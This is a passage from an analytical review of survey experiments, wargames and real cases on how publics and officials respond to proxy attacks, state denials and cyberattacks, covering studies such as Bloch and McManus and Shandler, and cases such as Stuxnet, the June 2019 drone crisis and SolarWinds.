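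A proxy attack gives people who want to punish someone a target that seems both guilty and safe to strike. If Iran's own army attacks instead, punishing insurgents makes little sense, so anyone who wants to punish the attacker has to accept the risk of hitting Iran. Fear of a wider war can't be the whole explanation, because attacking Iran would be dangerous whoever had fought in Somalia.

If this is right, the sponsor's protection depends on the proxy still being there to attack. Researchers could test that by adding a version in which all the attackers die in the attack. If support for an armed attack on Iran stayed near 7 per cent, using a proxy would protect the sponsor even with no proxy left to attack. If support rose towards 27 per cent, the sponsor had been protected mainly because respondents could retaliate against the proxy instead. The result would matter to a state thinking of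 hiring a few hackers, who could scatter afterwards and would be much harder to bomb than a militia with camps and vehicles.

#### Proxies compared with hacking

Both forms of deniability lowered support for an armed attack on Iran, by about 21 points when it used a proxy and about 8 points when it used a cyberattack. A state that combines the two can't count on getting both reductions in full, because support was already down to 7 per cent with a proxy.

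The difference is clearer when armed and cyber operations against a state are counted together. Attacking through the sponsored group lowered support for such operations by about 32 points, while a cyberattack had a slightly positive estimated effect. Cadets who read about a cyberattack were still willing to strike the state behind it, but more of them wanted to do so with cyber operations.

### Less blame, but no less force

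Williamson's *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (2024) reports experiments in three surveys of ordinary Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When these countries used proxies, respondents blamed the foreign governments modestly less and were less inclined to demand sanctions on those governments' senior leaders. But using proxies did not affect attitudes towards more forceful responses by the United States.

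The two studies agree if the important distinction is between how much force people want and whom they want it used against. Among the cadets, using a proxy did not reduce demand for military action either. Compared with an attack by Iran's army, an attack by the sponsored group raised the share who wanted an armed or cyber operation against somebody by 5 points, which could be chance. An attack by the group with no stated sponsor raised it by 10 points, which probably isn't chance. But the share who wanted to attack a state fell.

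Suppose that after an attack by a state's army, 70 per cent of people want military action, including 45 per cent of people who want to strike that state. After an attack by a proxy, 70 per cent might still want military action, but only 10 per cent might want to strike the state that sponsored it. A survey that asked about the use of force in general would show no difference between the two attacks, while one that asked about striking the sponsor would show a 35-point fall in support.

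This would also explain why support in Williamson's results fell for sanctioning leaders but not for using force. That pattern is odd if proxies work by reducing blame, because people want to be surer of guilt before they support a severe punishment, so support for force should have fallen at least as much. But sanctions on a country's leaders make sense only if those leaders are to blame, while military force can be directed at whoever is blamed, including a militia.

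Other explanations are possible. Perhaps few of Williamson's respondents favoured force to begin with, in which case a proxy could not have lowered support much. Respondents who pictured strikes on China or Russia may have opposed them for fear of nuclear war, regardless of who carried out the attack. If many respondents took a forceful response to mean a strike on the sponsor itself, the two studies do disagree, perhaps because of the cadets' training or because the cadets had to choose a single response. Asking a sample of the public to rate armed action against the proxy and against the sponsor separately would settle most of these questions.

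Studies of real crises have found a similar split. Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues (2022) found in *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises* that states were more likely to respond with violence when a proxy had triggered the crisis, whether or not the trigger was itself violent. START, a terrorism research consortium, reported from the same team's work that using a proxy almost guarantees a violent crisis but can partly insulate the sponsor from it. These correlations suggest that the cadets' preference for hitting the proxy also exists outside the classroom, although states may turn to proxies mainly in conflicts that were already likely to become violent.

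### Denying the obvious

Iran issues no denial in the Somali scenario. Sukin and Hedgecock treated proxies and cyberattacks as inherently deniable and counted silence as an implicit denial. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a denial from the effects of other differences between an insurgent group and an army.

Bloch and McManus tested the effect of denial alone. In their main experiment, 954 Americans read a fictional news report in which warships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two. Independent observers said the ships looked like Iranian naval vessels, and Iran's foreign minister either claimed responsibility or denied any involvement. Respondents rated their support for condemning Iran, imposing sanctions, launching airstrikes and going to war, and the researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

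The denial lowered the average score by nearly 14 points. Average support for airstrikes, rated on a five-point scale, fell by 22 per cent, the largest proportional drop of the four.

Bloch and McManus then varied the accused country and the evidence. When the accused country was Qatar, the denial lowered the score by about 20 points among 477 new respondents, presumably because people more readily believe a country on better terms with the United States. For another 492 respondents, the scenario accused Iran again but added evidence from eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and investigative journalism. The denial then lowered the score by less than 3 points, a drop that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

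They considered three reasons why a denial might work. It might make people less sure who was responsible, make the attack look less like a public challenge that the United States had to meet to protect its reputation, or make the attack feel less insulting. In the main experiment, they estimated that reduced certainty accounted for 32 per cent of the effect, reputation for 22 per cent and insult for 10 per cent. For Qatar, reduced certainty accounted for 60 per cent. These estimates depend on the same strong assumptions as the mediation analysis in the railway experiment, but they are consistent with the finding that most of the effect disappeared when the evidence became overwhelming.

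A denial thus seems to work largely by creating uncertainty about who carried out the attack. Bloch and McManus found that the denial made people less certain of Iran's guilt even with all the extra evidence, so some people will apparently doubt almost any evidence. A denial does little to protect the attacker among people who see through it. Using the proxy in Somalia protected Iran even though most cadets thought Iran had strong ties to the group, so that protection probably came from something other than denial.

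The attacker's strength may also matter. Bloch and McManus cited an earlier experiment about an explosion at a NATO base, in which whether Russia denied or admitted responsibility made no significant difference to Americans' support for airstrikes or war. They used weaker countries in their own scenarios partly because escalation against such countries is less dangerous, so people are freer to support it. Support for airstrikes against a nuclear power such as Russia may be lower to begin with, which would leave less for a denial to reduce.

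Denials may have more effect on countries that were not attacked. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argued that the victims of an unclaimed attack are angrier than outsiders, and that anger makes people eager to blame someone and confident that they have the right culprit. Their experiment, in which 402 people read about a terrorist attack, gave this some support. If they are right, citizens of the attacked country could be convinced of a state's guilt while their country's allies, looking at the same evidence, hesitate to join in sanctions or lend their bases for a strike.

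## Which responses the public accepts

After an attack, citizens judge their own government's response as well as the attacker. If a limited hack satisfies people who wanted military action, a leader can retaliate without risking a war. Experiments suggest that Americans count cyberattacks as real force. They also slightly prefer cyberattacks to conventional strikes, but that preference seems to depend on a belief that hacking rarely kills anyone.

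### Keeping a threat by hacking

Leaders who publicly threaten force and then back down tend to lose approval at home. Political scientists call this loss audience costs, and they disagree about how much it matters in real crises. In theory, the risk of losing approval makes a leader's threats more believable, because an adversary can see that bluffing would hurt the leader politically. It can also pressure a leader to carry out a threat when they would now prefer to avoid a fight.

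Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, argued that cyber operations offer a way out of this trap. In a survey experiment, participants evaluated the leadership of a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. They considered even brief cyberattacks with little practical effect forceful enough to fulfil a threat of force, and the attacks satisfied their desire for military action. Shandler attributed this to voters' fascination with cyber conflict.

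Suppose a president threatens force unless a rival withdraws its troops from a border, and the rival keeps them there. Airstrikes could start a war, while doing nothing would break the president's word. The president instead orders a hack that shuts down the rival's defence ministry network for a day, and announces it. Voters see that the president acted, and the rival has lost too little to have a pressing reason to hit back.

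The more the public approves of a hack, the more of the audience cost a president avoids by ordering one instead of the threatened airstrikes. If 60 per cent of people would approve of a president who launched the airstrikes and 40 per cent of one who did nothing, the audience cost is 20 points. A hack with 57 per cent approval would avoid 17 of those points, but one with 45 per cent would avoid only 5. A president who promised a "forceful response" probably has more room to substitute a hack than one who promised to bomb an airfield.

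The escape also makes threats less frightening. If the rival knows that a token hack will satisfy American voters, it has less reason to believe that a public threat commits the president to a harsher response. Cyber operations could therefore make crises harder to prevent as well as easier to end.

A hack can satisfy only voters who hear about it. Announcing the operation gives up some of the secrecy that makes hacking attractive and makes the attack harder for the rival to ignore. But outsiders can rarely check how much damage a hack did, so the president can exaggerate it at home while the rival plays it down, and both publics may be content. This is much harder after an airstrike, because satellites can photograph the damage.

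#### Approval after the response fails

Survey respondents usually judge a response within minutes of reading about it, so their answers may not reflect how opinion would change later. Suppose a president responds to a rival's troops at the border by hacking the rival's network. The rival might restore the network by the next morning and leave its troops where they were. Opposition politicians would call the hack a stunt, and some voters who had approved of it might change their minds. Approval could even fall below what it would have been if the president had openly backed down, because people might feel deceived.

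Shandler's finding that inconsequential attacks were enough partly answers this objection, since it suggests that voters do not insist on serious damage. But doing little damage is different from visibly failing to change the rival's behaviour. Airstrikes often fail to change it too, so the relevant question is whether approval fades faster after a hack than after an airstrike. A researcher could test this by reinterviewing the same people a week later and telling all of them, whichever response they had read about, that the rival had not changed its behaviour.

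### Which weapons Americans would use

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared cyber operations with other weapons more directly. In January 2023 they ran a conjoint experiment with 1,046 American adults, recruited on the survey platform Prolific to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. In the scenario, Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships.

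The researchers randomised the target country, the weapon (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear), the chance of destroying the factory (65 or 95 per cent) and the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people). Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and then chose one from each pair.

With the stated death toll and chance of success held constant, approval was 0.06 points higher for cyber strikes than for conventional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (margin of error about 0.07). The researchers reported a significant preference for cyber strikes when respondents had to choose between two options. Both results are possible because a forced choice can reveal a slight preference between strikes that a person would rate the same.

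The advantage was larger when few people would die. The following approval scores come from the published estimates for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65 per cent chance of success.

| Weapon | "Some" deaths | "Many" deaths | "A massive amount" of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.06 | 2.55 | 2.19 |
| Conventional | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Cluster | 2.67 | 2.28 | 1.97 |
| Nuclear | 1.78 | 1.63 | 1.48 |

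When strikes caused "some" deaths, support for cyber strikes was 0.17 points higher than for conventional ones, a statistically significant difference. When they caused "many" deaths or more, the gap was about 0.01. The drop in that gap narrowly missed statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. If the drop is real, Americans prefer cyber strikes to conventional ones only when they kill relatively few people.

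The vague death tolls may also explain part of the 0.17-point lead. "Some" deaths could mean three people or fifty, and respondents may have pictured fewer victims for a hack than for a bombing, which would be a failure of information equivalence. Allison and colleagues avoided exact numbers because governments rarely know them in advance and because precise figures can numb people. Those are fair reasons, but giving some respondents an exact toll would have shown whether the lead depended on the vague wording.

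Even the highest-rated strikes in the table score close to 3, which means neither approval nor disapproval, so respondents tolerated cyber strikes more than they demanded them. They were also judging a first American strike on behalf of an ally, and might be more willing to use any of these weapons after an attack on the United States.

#### A faint line and a bright one

Respondents distinguished much less between cyber and conventional strikes than between conventional and nuclear ones. Approval was 0.91 points lower for nuclear strikes than for conventional ones, about fifteen times the average difference between cyber and conventional strikes. Approval was also more than 0.7 points lower for chemical and biological strikes than for conventional ones. If the public has a firebreak between cyber and conventional strikes, it is much weaker than the nuclear taboo that Farrell and Glaser used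 as their model.

That comparison is limited because the conflict in the scenario had already begun. Respondents may have assumed that conventional fighting was under way, in which case a conventional strike would not have introduced a new kind of force. The same respondents might be much less willing to support the first conventional strike in a dispute that had so far involved only cyberattacks.

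Fear of a counterattack doesn't obviously explain the ranking. Large majorities of respondents expected China to respond with a significant counterattack whatever the weapon. The figure was 87.1 per cent for conventional strikes and 87.6 per cent for chemical ones, although respondents approved of chemical strikes far less. Allison and colleagues concluded that the reasons for the ranking were mainly moral, but they did not ask how bad the counterattack would be. Someone could prefer a hack to a nuclear strike just because they expect China to retaliate in kind.

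#### Whether people care if a strike works

In the experiment, raising a cyber strike's chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent raised approval by about 0.22 points, compared with 0.27 for a conventional strike. The difference between those two effects is well within the margin of error, and there is no sign that people stop caring about results when the response is a cyber strike. The 0.22-point gain was also larger than the average advantage in approval that cyber strikes had over bombing.

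This is somewhat at odds with Shandler's finding that even inconsequential hacks satisfy people. The results may differ because the two experiments set different tasks. Respondents planning a strike on a factory want to destroy it, while those judging whether a president kept a promise may need to see only that the president did something forceful. If so, approval after a token hack could last as long as people are debating the president's resolve, but fall once they start debating whether the rival has changed its behaviour.

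### Polls on cyber retaliation

Support for a cyber response also depends on its target. Leffel's *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, but Are Divided on Best Response* reports a July 2021 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll on how the United States should respond to cyberattacks.

| Response to a cyberattack | Support |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | 85% |
| Cyberattacks on government computer systems | 59% |
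| Airstrikes on military targets | 41% |
| Cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure | 35% |

Hacking a government's computers was 18 points more popular than bombing its military, but hacking its civilian infrastructure was slightly less popular than the bombing. Many people seem to have cared more about sparing civilians than about avoiding conventional force.

Another poll suggests that cyberattacks are less appealing to people who are not already calling for force. In spring 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov asked Americans whether launching cyberattacks on Russia in response was a good idea. Only 38 per cent said it was, 33 per cent said it was a bad idea and the rest were unsure. Support was similar for sending soldiers to Ukraine to help without fighting (35 per cent) and much higher for sending weapons (62 per cent). Leffel inferred that Americans saw cyberattacks on Russia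 as a significant escalation from non-military aid.

Shandler's argument concerns a leader who has already threatened force, but the American government had made no such threat over Ukraine. A cyberattack may relieve people who expect airstrikes but alarm those who expect sanctions. It could therefore reduce the pressure on a president who has promised force, yet be an unpopular way to start a confrontation. Leffel acknowledged that fear of Russia in particular may also have reduced support.

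### Honouring a promise to an ally

A treaty is also a public promise to use force, and a cyber response might be an easy way to keep it. NATO and the US-Japan alliance have both stated that their defence commitments extend to cyberattacks. *Public Opinion and Alliance Commitments in Cybersecurity* found that reminding people of the American commitment to defend Britain or Japan raised support for cyber retaliation after an attack on that ally, but did not significantly raise support for conventional retaliation.

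That pattern looks like the substitution that Shandler described, in which people are willing to keep the promise as long as keeping it means hacking. But a significant result for one response and a non-significant one for the other does not prove that the two effects differ. Average support for both responses was also below 3.5, the midpoint of the six-point scale, so Americans leaned slightly against retaliating for an ally. A reminder of the treaty made them somewhat more supportive of retaliating with a cyberattack.

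The treaty itself may have a larger effect than the reminder. Britain and Japan are well-known US allies, so many people who read no reminder probably had the commitment in mind anyway. Measuring the treaty's effect would require a comparison with a country that has no treaty with the United States.

The reminder raised support for both kinds of retaliation more among respondents who knew more about cybersecurity. For each standard deviation increase in knowledge (0.24, on a measure with a mean of 0.29), the reminder added about 0.19 points more support for cyber retaliation and 0.15 points more for conventional retaliation. The estimate for conventional retaliation is barely distinguishable from zero. If it holds up, well-informed people treat the promise as covering military force too, and cyber retaliation alone might not satisfy them.

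The researchers suggested that officials would resemble these better-informed respondents. That is plausible, but they did not assign knowledge at random, and people who study cybersecurity may differ in other ways, such as caring more about foreign policy. The experiment also left out allies, who have the most at stake. An ally that has lost a hundred citizens may see a day of disruption in a Russian ministry as a broken promise, even if Americans approve of the response.

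### Mild to suffer, sufficient to use

People seem to judge cyber force differently depending on which side uses it. Kreps and Schneider found that people want less retaliation after a hack on their own country than after a conventional attack with the same effects. But Shandler's participants accepted even a trivial hack by their own president as real force, so the public may consider a cyberattack strong enough to count as a response.

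The two judgements can be consistent. A person can think a hack is less serious than a bombing and still think it serious enough to keep a promise to retaliate. Both judgements could also come from a wish to avoid war, since someone who dreads escalation has reason to play down a hack against their own country and to accept a hack as sufficient punishment. Alternatively, people may overrate whatever their own side does.

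If the publics of two hostile countries both judge hacks this way, exchanges of cyberattacks should die down. Suppose each public reacts to a hack as though it had done 80 per cent of its actual damage, and is satisfied once its own hack has done three quarters of the damage it wanted to inflict. Each response then does 60 per cent as much damage as the attack before it (0.8 × 0.75). An exchange that starts with $100 million of damage continues with $60 million, $36 million and about $22 million. If people judged both sides' hacks by their actual damage, every round would do $100 million of damage. The percentages are invented, and governments may hit harder than their citizens require, but the example shows how the asymmetry could calm a conflict even while both sides keep retaliating.

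#### When hacking turns deadly

The calming effect may disappear after a deadly attack. Shandler, Gross and Canetti (2021), in *A fragile public preference for cyber strikes*, surveyed 2,585 people in the United States, Britain and Israel in two experiments. In the first, respondents watched television news reports of terrorist attacks and then rated possible forms of retaliation. Respondents strongly supported cyber strikes overall, but those who had watched a lethal cyberattack no longer preferred them to conventional strikes. The second experiment suggested that this was because seeing destructive cyberattacks made people less likely to think of hacking as the less lethal option, which reduced its appeal.

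These experiments are probably not independent of the railway experiment. The sample sizes of that study and its follow-up, 1,848 and 737, add up to exactly 2,585, and the countries and the news format match. If the data are the same, they help to settle whether the averaged results hid a reluctance to answer a lethal hack with missiles. Such a reluctance should have made the preference for cyber strikes especially strong after the lethal hack, but the preference disappeared.

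The result also fits Allison and colleagues' finding that respondents showed a preference for cyber strikes only when the death toll was low. Neither study is conclusive alone, but together they suggest that people like cyber strikes because they think of them as bloodless, and that the first hack to kill many people could change opinions about using cyber weapons as well as about being attacked with them. Shandler, Gross and Canetti concluded that the fragility of this preference encourages military escalation in the short term. Leaders would lose a way to avoid airstrikes when public demand for them was highest.

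#### Testing both halves in one sample

None of these experiments tests the whole asymmetry in one sample. Shandler, Gross and Canetti came close by varying the means of attack at random and then asking the same people about cyber and conventional retaliation. Sukin and Hedgecock did something similar with the West Point cadets, few of whom chose a cyber operation after an armed attack. But neither study asked whether people would be satisfied with a response other than the one they wanted. A cadet who would have chosen an armed operation might still have approved of a president who hacked the attacker instead.

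A single factorial experiment could test how the public judges hacks both as attacks and as retaliation. Half of the respondents would read that hackers had attacked their country, and half that bombers had done the same damage. They would then say what retaliation they wanted, which would show whether they consider being hacked milder than being bombed. Next, they would read that the president had responded with a hack, with airstrikes or not at all, and say whether they approved and whether the country should do more. These answers would show whether they accept a hack as sufficient retaliation.

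The design would also show whether retaliating with a hack satisfies people as much after a bombing as after another hack, which matters to a leader looking for a way out of a crisis. It would need a large sample. With 2,400 people, each of the six groups would have 400, and the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be about 7 percentage points. To answer this question, the researcher would have to compare two such differences, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

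## Wargames, expert samples and real incidents compared with the surveys

Cyberattacks have rarely led to military retaliation in wargames or real crises, which fits the survey finding that people want less retaliation after a cyberattack than after a bombing. But the main wargames did not include a cyberattack that killed people, and no known cyberattack has killed as many people as some survey scenarios describe. There is therefore almost no evidence from outside the surveys about deadly cyberattacks, on which the survey experiments disagree. There is better evidence that public opinion influences the politicians and officers who would decide how to respond.

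### A crisis between Green and Purple

*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano 2019, Atlantic Council) reported a crisis simulation run as a large survey. The polling firm YouGov asked roughly 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel to advise Green, a fictional state in a crisis with its rival, Purple. The two nuclear-armed states had a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had helped trigger the crisis and whether Green could respond by cyber means.

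| Respondents in | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 51% | 10% |
| Russia | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Israel | 47% | 47% | 6% |

Escalation was the least popular choice everywhere, and a cyber incident made little difference to support for it. In each country, the share who wanted to escalate varied by less than 3 percentage points across the four versions of the scenario.

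This doesn't contradict the cyber gap, because Jensen and Valeriano compared a crisis that involved a cyber incident with one that did not, rather than a hack with an equally harmful bombing. Few people wanted to escalate in any version, so a cyber incident could hardly have lowered the share much further. "Escalate" also had an unusual meaning here. It covered expelling diplomats and imposing a full economic embargo, while a show of military force counted as proportional, so the 10 per cent of Americans who chose to escalate did not all want airstrikes.

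Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations give states a way out of a crisis. Among Americans, 110 of roughly 500 respondents chose a show of force when Green had no cyber options, compared with 66 of roughly 500 when it did. The drop looks like the substitution Shandler described, in which a hack takes the place of conventional force, but it could also come from the longer list of choices that included the cyber options. Adding almost any options to a list draws choices away from those already on it. The researchers could have tested whether hacking has a special appeal by giving a third group an equally long list whose extra options had nothing to do with computers.

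The two researchers also ran a tabletop version, in which more than 250 students, officials, officers and business people worked from packets that resembled White House briefing papers (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, *Wargames as Data*, 2023). Few players wanted to escalate.

Officials in some older wargames were wary of cyber weapons for a different reason: they worried that hacking would raise the risk of nuclear war. Jensen and Valeriano cite Schneider's analysis of games held between 2011 and 2016, in which government players launched cyberattacks only after conventional strikes. This order suggests that not everyone sees cyber operations as the least escalatory option.

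### Hacking an enemy's nuclear command

Players showed much less of that caution in a larger game, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). The 580 players, 71 per cent of them American, formed 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and taken over the region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

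The organisers told some teams, chosen at random, that they had an exploit, meaning a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and temporarily stop it from launching. Some teams, also chosen at random, learned that the neighbour had an exploit against them. No hack hit the players, so the game measured how willing people were to use a cyberattack and how they reacted to the threat of one, but not whether they would retaliate after one.

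In the first scenario, teams mostly relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, although 40 per cent hacked military targets. No team used nuclear weapons. After the invasion, 85 per cent of teams launched air attacks, 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, even when the neighbour had one. Many scholars had expected the opposite, that a country would be tempted to fire first if it feared that a hack would disable its arsenal. Among teams with an exploit, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons if they were safe from hacking themselves and 11 per cent did if they were not. Each group had about 28 teams, so these figures correspond to roughly six teams and three. Chance could easily produce the difference between six and three, but it would very rarely put all nine among the teams with an exploit.

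Schneider and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Players trusted the exploit more than they worried about the vulnerability, although both had been described in nearly identical, hedged language. In the second scenario, more than 80 per cent of the teams with an exploit used it. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without one also wrote an exploit into their plans.

Players often argued that the hack was less escalatory because it was less visible and the enemy might not trace it. Similarly, the public tends to regard cyberattacks as milder than bombing. But in the second scenario, about half of the teams that planned to use the hack against the neighbour's nuclear forces combined it with physical force. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable those forces, 20 relied on the hack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four planned attacks without it.

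In the first scenario, one team planned for nuclear retaliation against a cyberattack. It authorised lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons if the neighbour either used nuclear weapons or successfully hacked the command system. This is only one team, but its members evidently cared more about what a hack disabled than about whether the attack was a hack. Farrell and Glaser expected people to judge attacks on important military systems this way. Leal and Musgrave found that targets matter little, but a nuclear command system may be an exception.

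Games also show how a group changes its members' choices, which a survey of individuals cannot. One player reported being overruled and "impeached" as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons. If groups often restrain their most aggressive members, a cabinet will be less likely to strike than its members' average private opinion implies. A group can also become more aggressive, as when a confident minister talks doubtful colleagues into an attack.

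Neither the large game nor Jensen and Valeriano's had an opponent who could respond to the players' moves. Reddie and colleagues point out that the adversary in the large game followed a script, and that players' choices in the first scenario did not affect the second. This makes the teams easy to compare, but it rules out the sequence that worries people most, in which each side retaliates for the other's last move. Escalation can be unlikely in a single move but likely over many. If the two sides took turns, and each turn carried an independent 10 per cent chance of escalation, the chance of at least one escalation in ten turns would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

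### How experts rank hostile acts

Foreign policy experts seem to rank hostile acts much as the public does. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, surveyed experts in several countries and used their answers to build an escalation ladder. The experts ranked actions higher the more physically present and visible they were. Most cyber operations should therefore rank low, because hackers can work remotely and leave nothing visible behind. This suggests that the public's milder reaction to hacking is probably not due to ignorance alone.

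The ranking supports the means-based view only in part, because visibility is closely related to covertness. Visible acts are usually easier to trace, so experts may have ranked them higher partly because the victim would know whom to blame. Physical presence and visibility also don't always occur together. A saboteur who plants explosives at a power station by night is physically present but hard to see, while a hack that blacks out a capital has very visible effects without any physical presence. Experts could agree on the ladder as a whole and still disagree about which of those two acts is worse.

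A ranking also doesn't show how far apart its items are. Experts might place an airstrike just above a destructive hack or far above it, and the order would be the same. About a third of the West Point cadets surveyed by Sukin and Hedgecock chose armed force in response to a cyberattack, which gives some idea of the distance.

### Stuxnet and the bombing of al-Kibar

Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* (Healey 2022) counts it among the cyberattacks that came closest to a physical attack, yet it did not cause an especially dangerous crisis.

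Iran's restraint is compatible with all three views of retaliation, because the attack killed nobody, used software and was covert. The operators at Natanz did not at first realise that anyone was sabotaging their machines, and no government claimed responsibility. Iran would also probably have lost a war with either suspect. Because all these factors favoured restraint, the case can't show which of them mattered.

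A more useful comparison for Stuxnet is a conventional attack on a similar target. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's al-Kibar nuclear facility, and Syria did not strike back. Sukin and Hedgecock note that Israel then stayed silent about the raid for more than a decade. Because Syria held back even after a bombing, the restraint after Stuxnet may have had nothing to do with it being a cyberattack. The attacker's silence may have helped in both cases, because a victim that has not been publicly humiliated has less need to respond.

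### The drone and the hack of June 2019

The best-known example of a hack replacing an airstrike comes from June 2019. Iran had attacked several oil tankers and then shot down an American surveillance drone. According to Healey, President Trump cancelled airstrikes at the last minute because he feared that casualties would lead to further escalation, but he let a non-lethal cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead. Iran's supreme leader blocked any large, direct retaliation, and Iran responded only by hacking.

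Jensen and Valeriano see this as a crisis that a cyber option helped to calm, but nobody knows what Trump would have done without one. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part I* offered a good rival explanation, arguing that the crisis did not become a war because the Global Hawk was a drone, and it is much harder to start a war over lost equipment than over a death. The article drew on wargames in which Lin-Greenberg varied whether a downed aircraft had people on board and found more restraint when nobody was on board.

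Later events fit that explanation better. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed and, within days, killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. It could have hacked Iran again instead. The two crises differed in other ways, including an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad just before Soleimani was killed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the contractor's death. But it suggests that a cyber response is more attractive when the original attack has not killed anyone. The surveys likewise found more support for airstrikes when the attack had killed people.

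### What Americans wanted after SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a rare case of a real hack that pollsters asked about while it was in the news. Most Americans wanted to punish Russia: 42 per cent preferred an offensive response and another 42 per cent preferred sanctions. Only 9 per cent wanted nothing more than a public denunciation, and 6 per cent opposed any response. The headline in The National Interest described the public as reticent to retaliate because fewer than half preferred an offensive response, but sanctions are also a form of retaliation.

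The poll allows a rough check on whether lack of attention made respondents less aggressive about SolarWinds than about an imagined physical theft of data. Of the 48 per cent who had seen at least some news about SolarWinds, 39 per cent supported a cyber response, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. Overall support was therefore about 33 per cent. If everyone had followed the news and answered like the better informed, it would have been 6 points higher. Support for an offensive response was at least 25 points lower for SolarWinds than for the imagined physical attack, so lack of attention probably explains only a minor part of the difference. This assumes that reading the news changes opinions. If hawkish people follow such stories more closely, lack of attention explains even less.

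Timing is a more plausible explanation. The hackers had been inside the networks since about March 2020, and their victims found out only in December. Hedgecock and Sukin found that delays like this reduce support for retaliation. The hackers were also stealing information, which many governments regard as ordinary espionage, whereas the hypothetical theft was labelled a "physical, in-person attack". The poll can't separate these explanations, but its results match the Biden administration's response in April 2021, which was to impose sanctions on Russia and expel ten of its diplomats.

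### Why past restraint proves little

Healey wrote in March 2022 that no state had ever answered a rival state's cyberattack with a physical reprisal. The cases closest to an exception occurred during fighting. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Hamas was already firing rockets at Israel. When hackers disrupted Iran's Bank Sepah in June 2025, Israel and Iran were already bombing each other. These cases don't show whether the hack alone would have led to an airstrike.

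Attackers choose which attacks to carry out, so the record is weaker evidence of public restraint than it would be if attacks happened at random. Suppose 20 of 100 possible cyberattacks would provoke airstrikes. If attackers can identify and avoid those 20, the other 80 may all take place without an airstrike in response. An observer might conclude that hacking never provokes military force, even though fear of military force prevented the worst attacks. *Cyber legalism* (Kello 2021) makes the related policy argument that deterrence has worked against cyberattacks destructive enough to count as war but failed against those below that threshold.

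Known cyberattacks have also been far less deadly than the hypothetical ones in the surveys. Even if countries had always shown restraint after thefts, leaks and blackouts, that would not show how a country would respond to a cyberattack on a power station that killed a thousand people.

Secrecy distorts the record further. Reddie and colleagues note that sophisticated attacks by states are more likely to remain classified, while cruder attacks by other groups may be overrepresented in public data. Governments can also hide their responses, but Kello doubts that they have secretly punished attackers much harder than anyone has observed. He quotes a former senior British official who said that silence usually meant "nothing actually happened". Still, the public can't demand retaliation for an attack it hasn't heard of, so a government's restraint after a secret attack doesn't show what voters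 would have wanted.

Governments may also hold back for reasons unrelated to voters. The Obama administration called North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Pictures a serious national security matter, then imposed sanctions that Kello considers weak. He argues that Western governments do not tolerate such attacks but lack a doctrine for punishing acts that are neither war nor normal peacetime rivalry. If he is right, the public may often have wanted a stronger response than its government gave. The Chicago Council poll, in which most Americans supported hacking the attacker's government, is consistent with this.

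Healey adds that cyber conflict developed during a fairly calm period, when large states generally wanted to avoid war. He and the political scientist Robert Jervis described an "escalation inversion", in which the features of cyber operations that relieve pressure in calm times make a severe crisis worse. For example, a country that expects war within days may launch its cyberattacks early, before the enemy can repair its defences. By this argument, the calm years are a poor guide to more dangerous ones. Healey still put the chance of cyber conflict escalating into a war between Russia and NATO over Ukraine at under 10 per cent.

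### Do leaders follow the public?

Survey results matter for deterrence only if opinion affects decisions. It is hard to tell from history whether it does, because leaders try to shape opinion and may also favour the same policies as voters for their own reasons. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports an experiment on politicians that avoided this problem.

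The participants were 87 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In the scenario, which is given in the article's supplementary information, ten armed terrorists come through a tunnel from Lebanon, planning to take hostages in an Israeli town. Soldiers catch some of them and the rest escape. The government is considering an attack on the group's bases in Lebanon, and the security establishment is divided. Half of the politicians read that the public strongly supported an attack, with more than 75 per cent of voters in favour and citizens demonstrating for it. The other half read that the public opposed it just as strongly.

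The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. They also expected a government that defied public opinion on war to suffer serious political damage. The evidence is unusually direct because 43 per cent of participants had served as ministers or deputy ministers. But each group had only about 43 people, so the margin of error on the difference is around 20 points and the estimate of the effect is imprecise.

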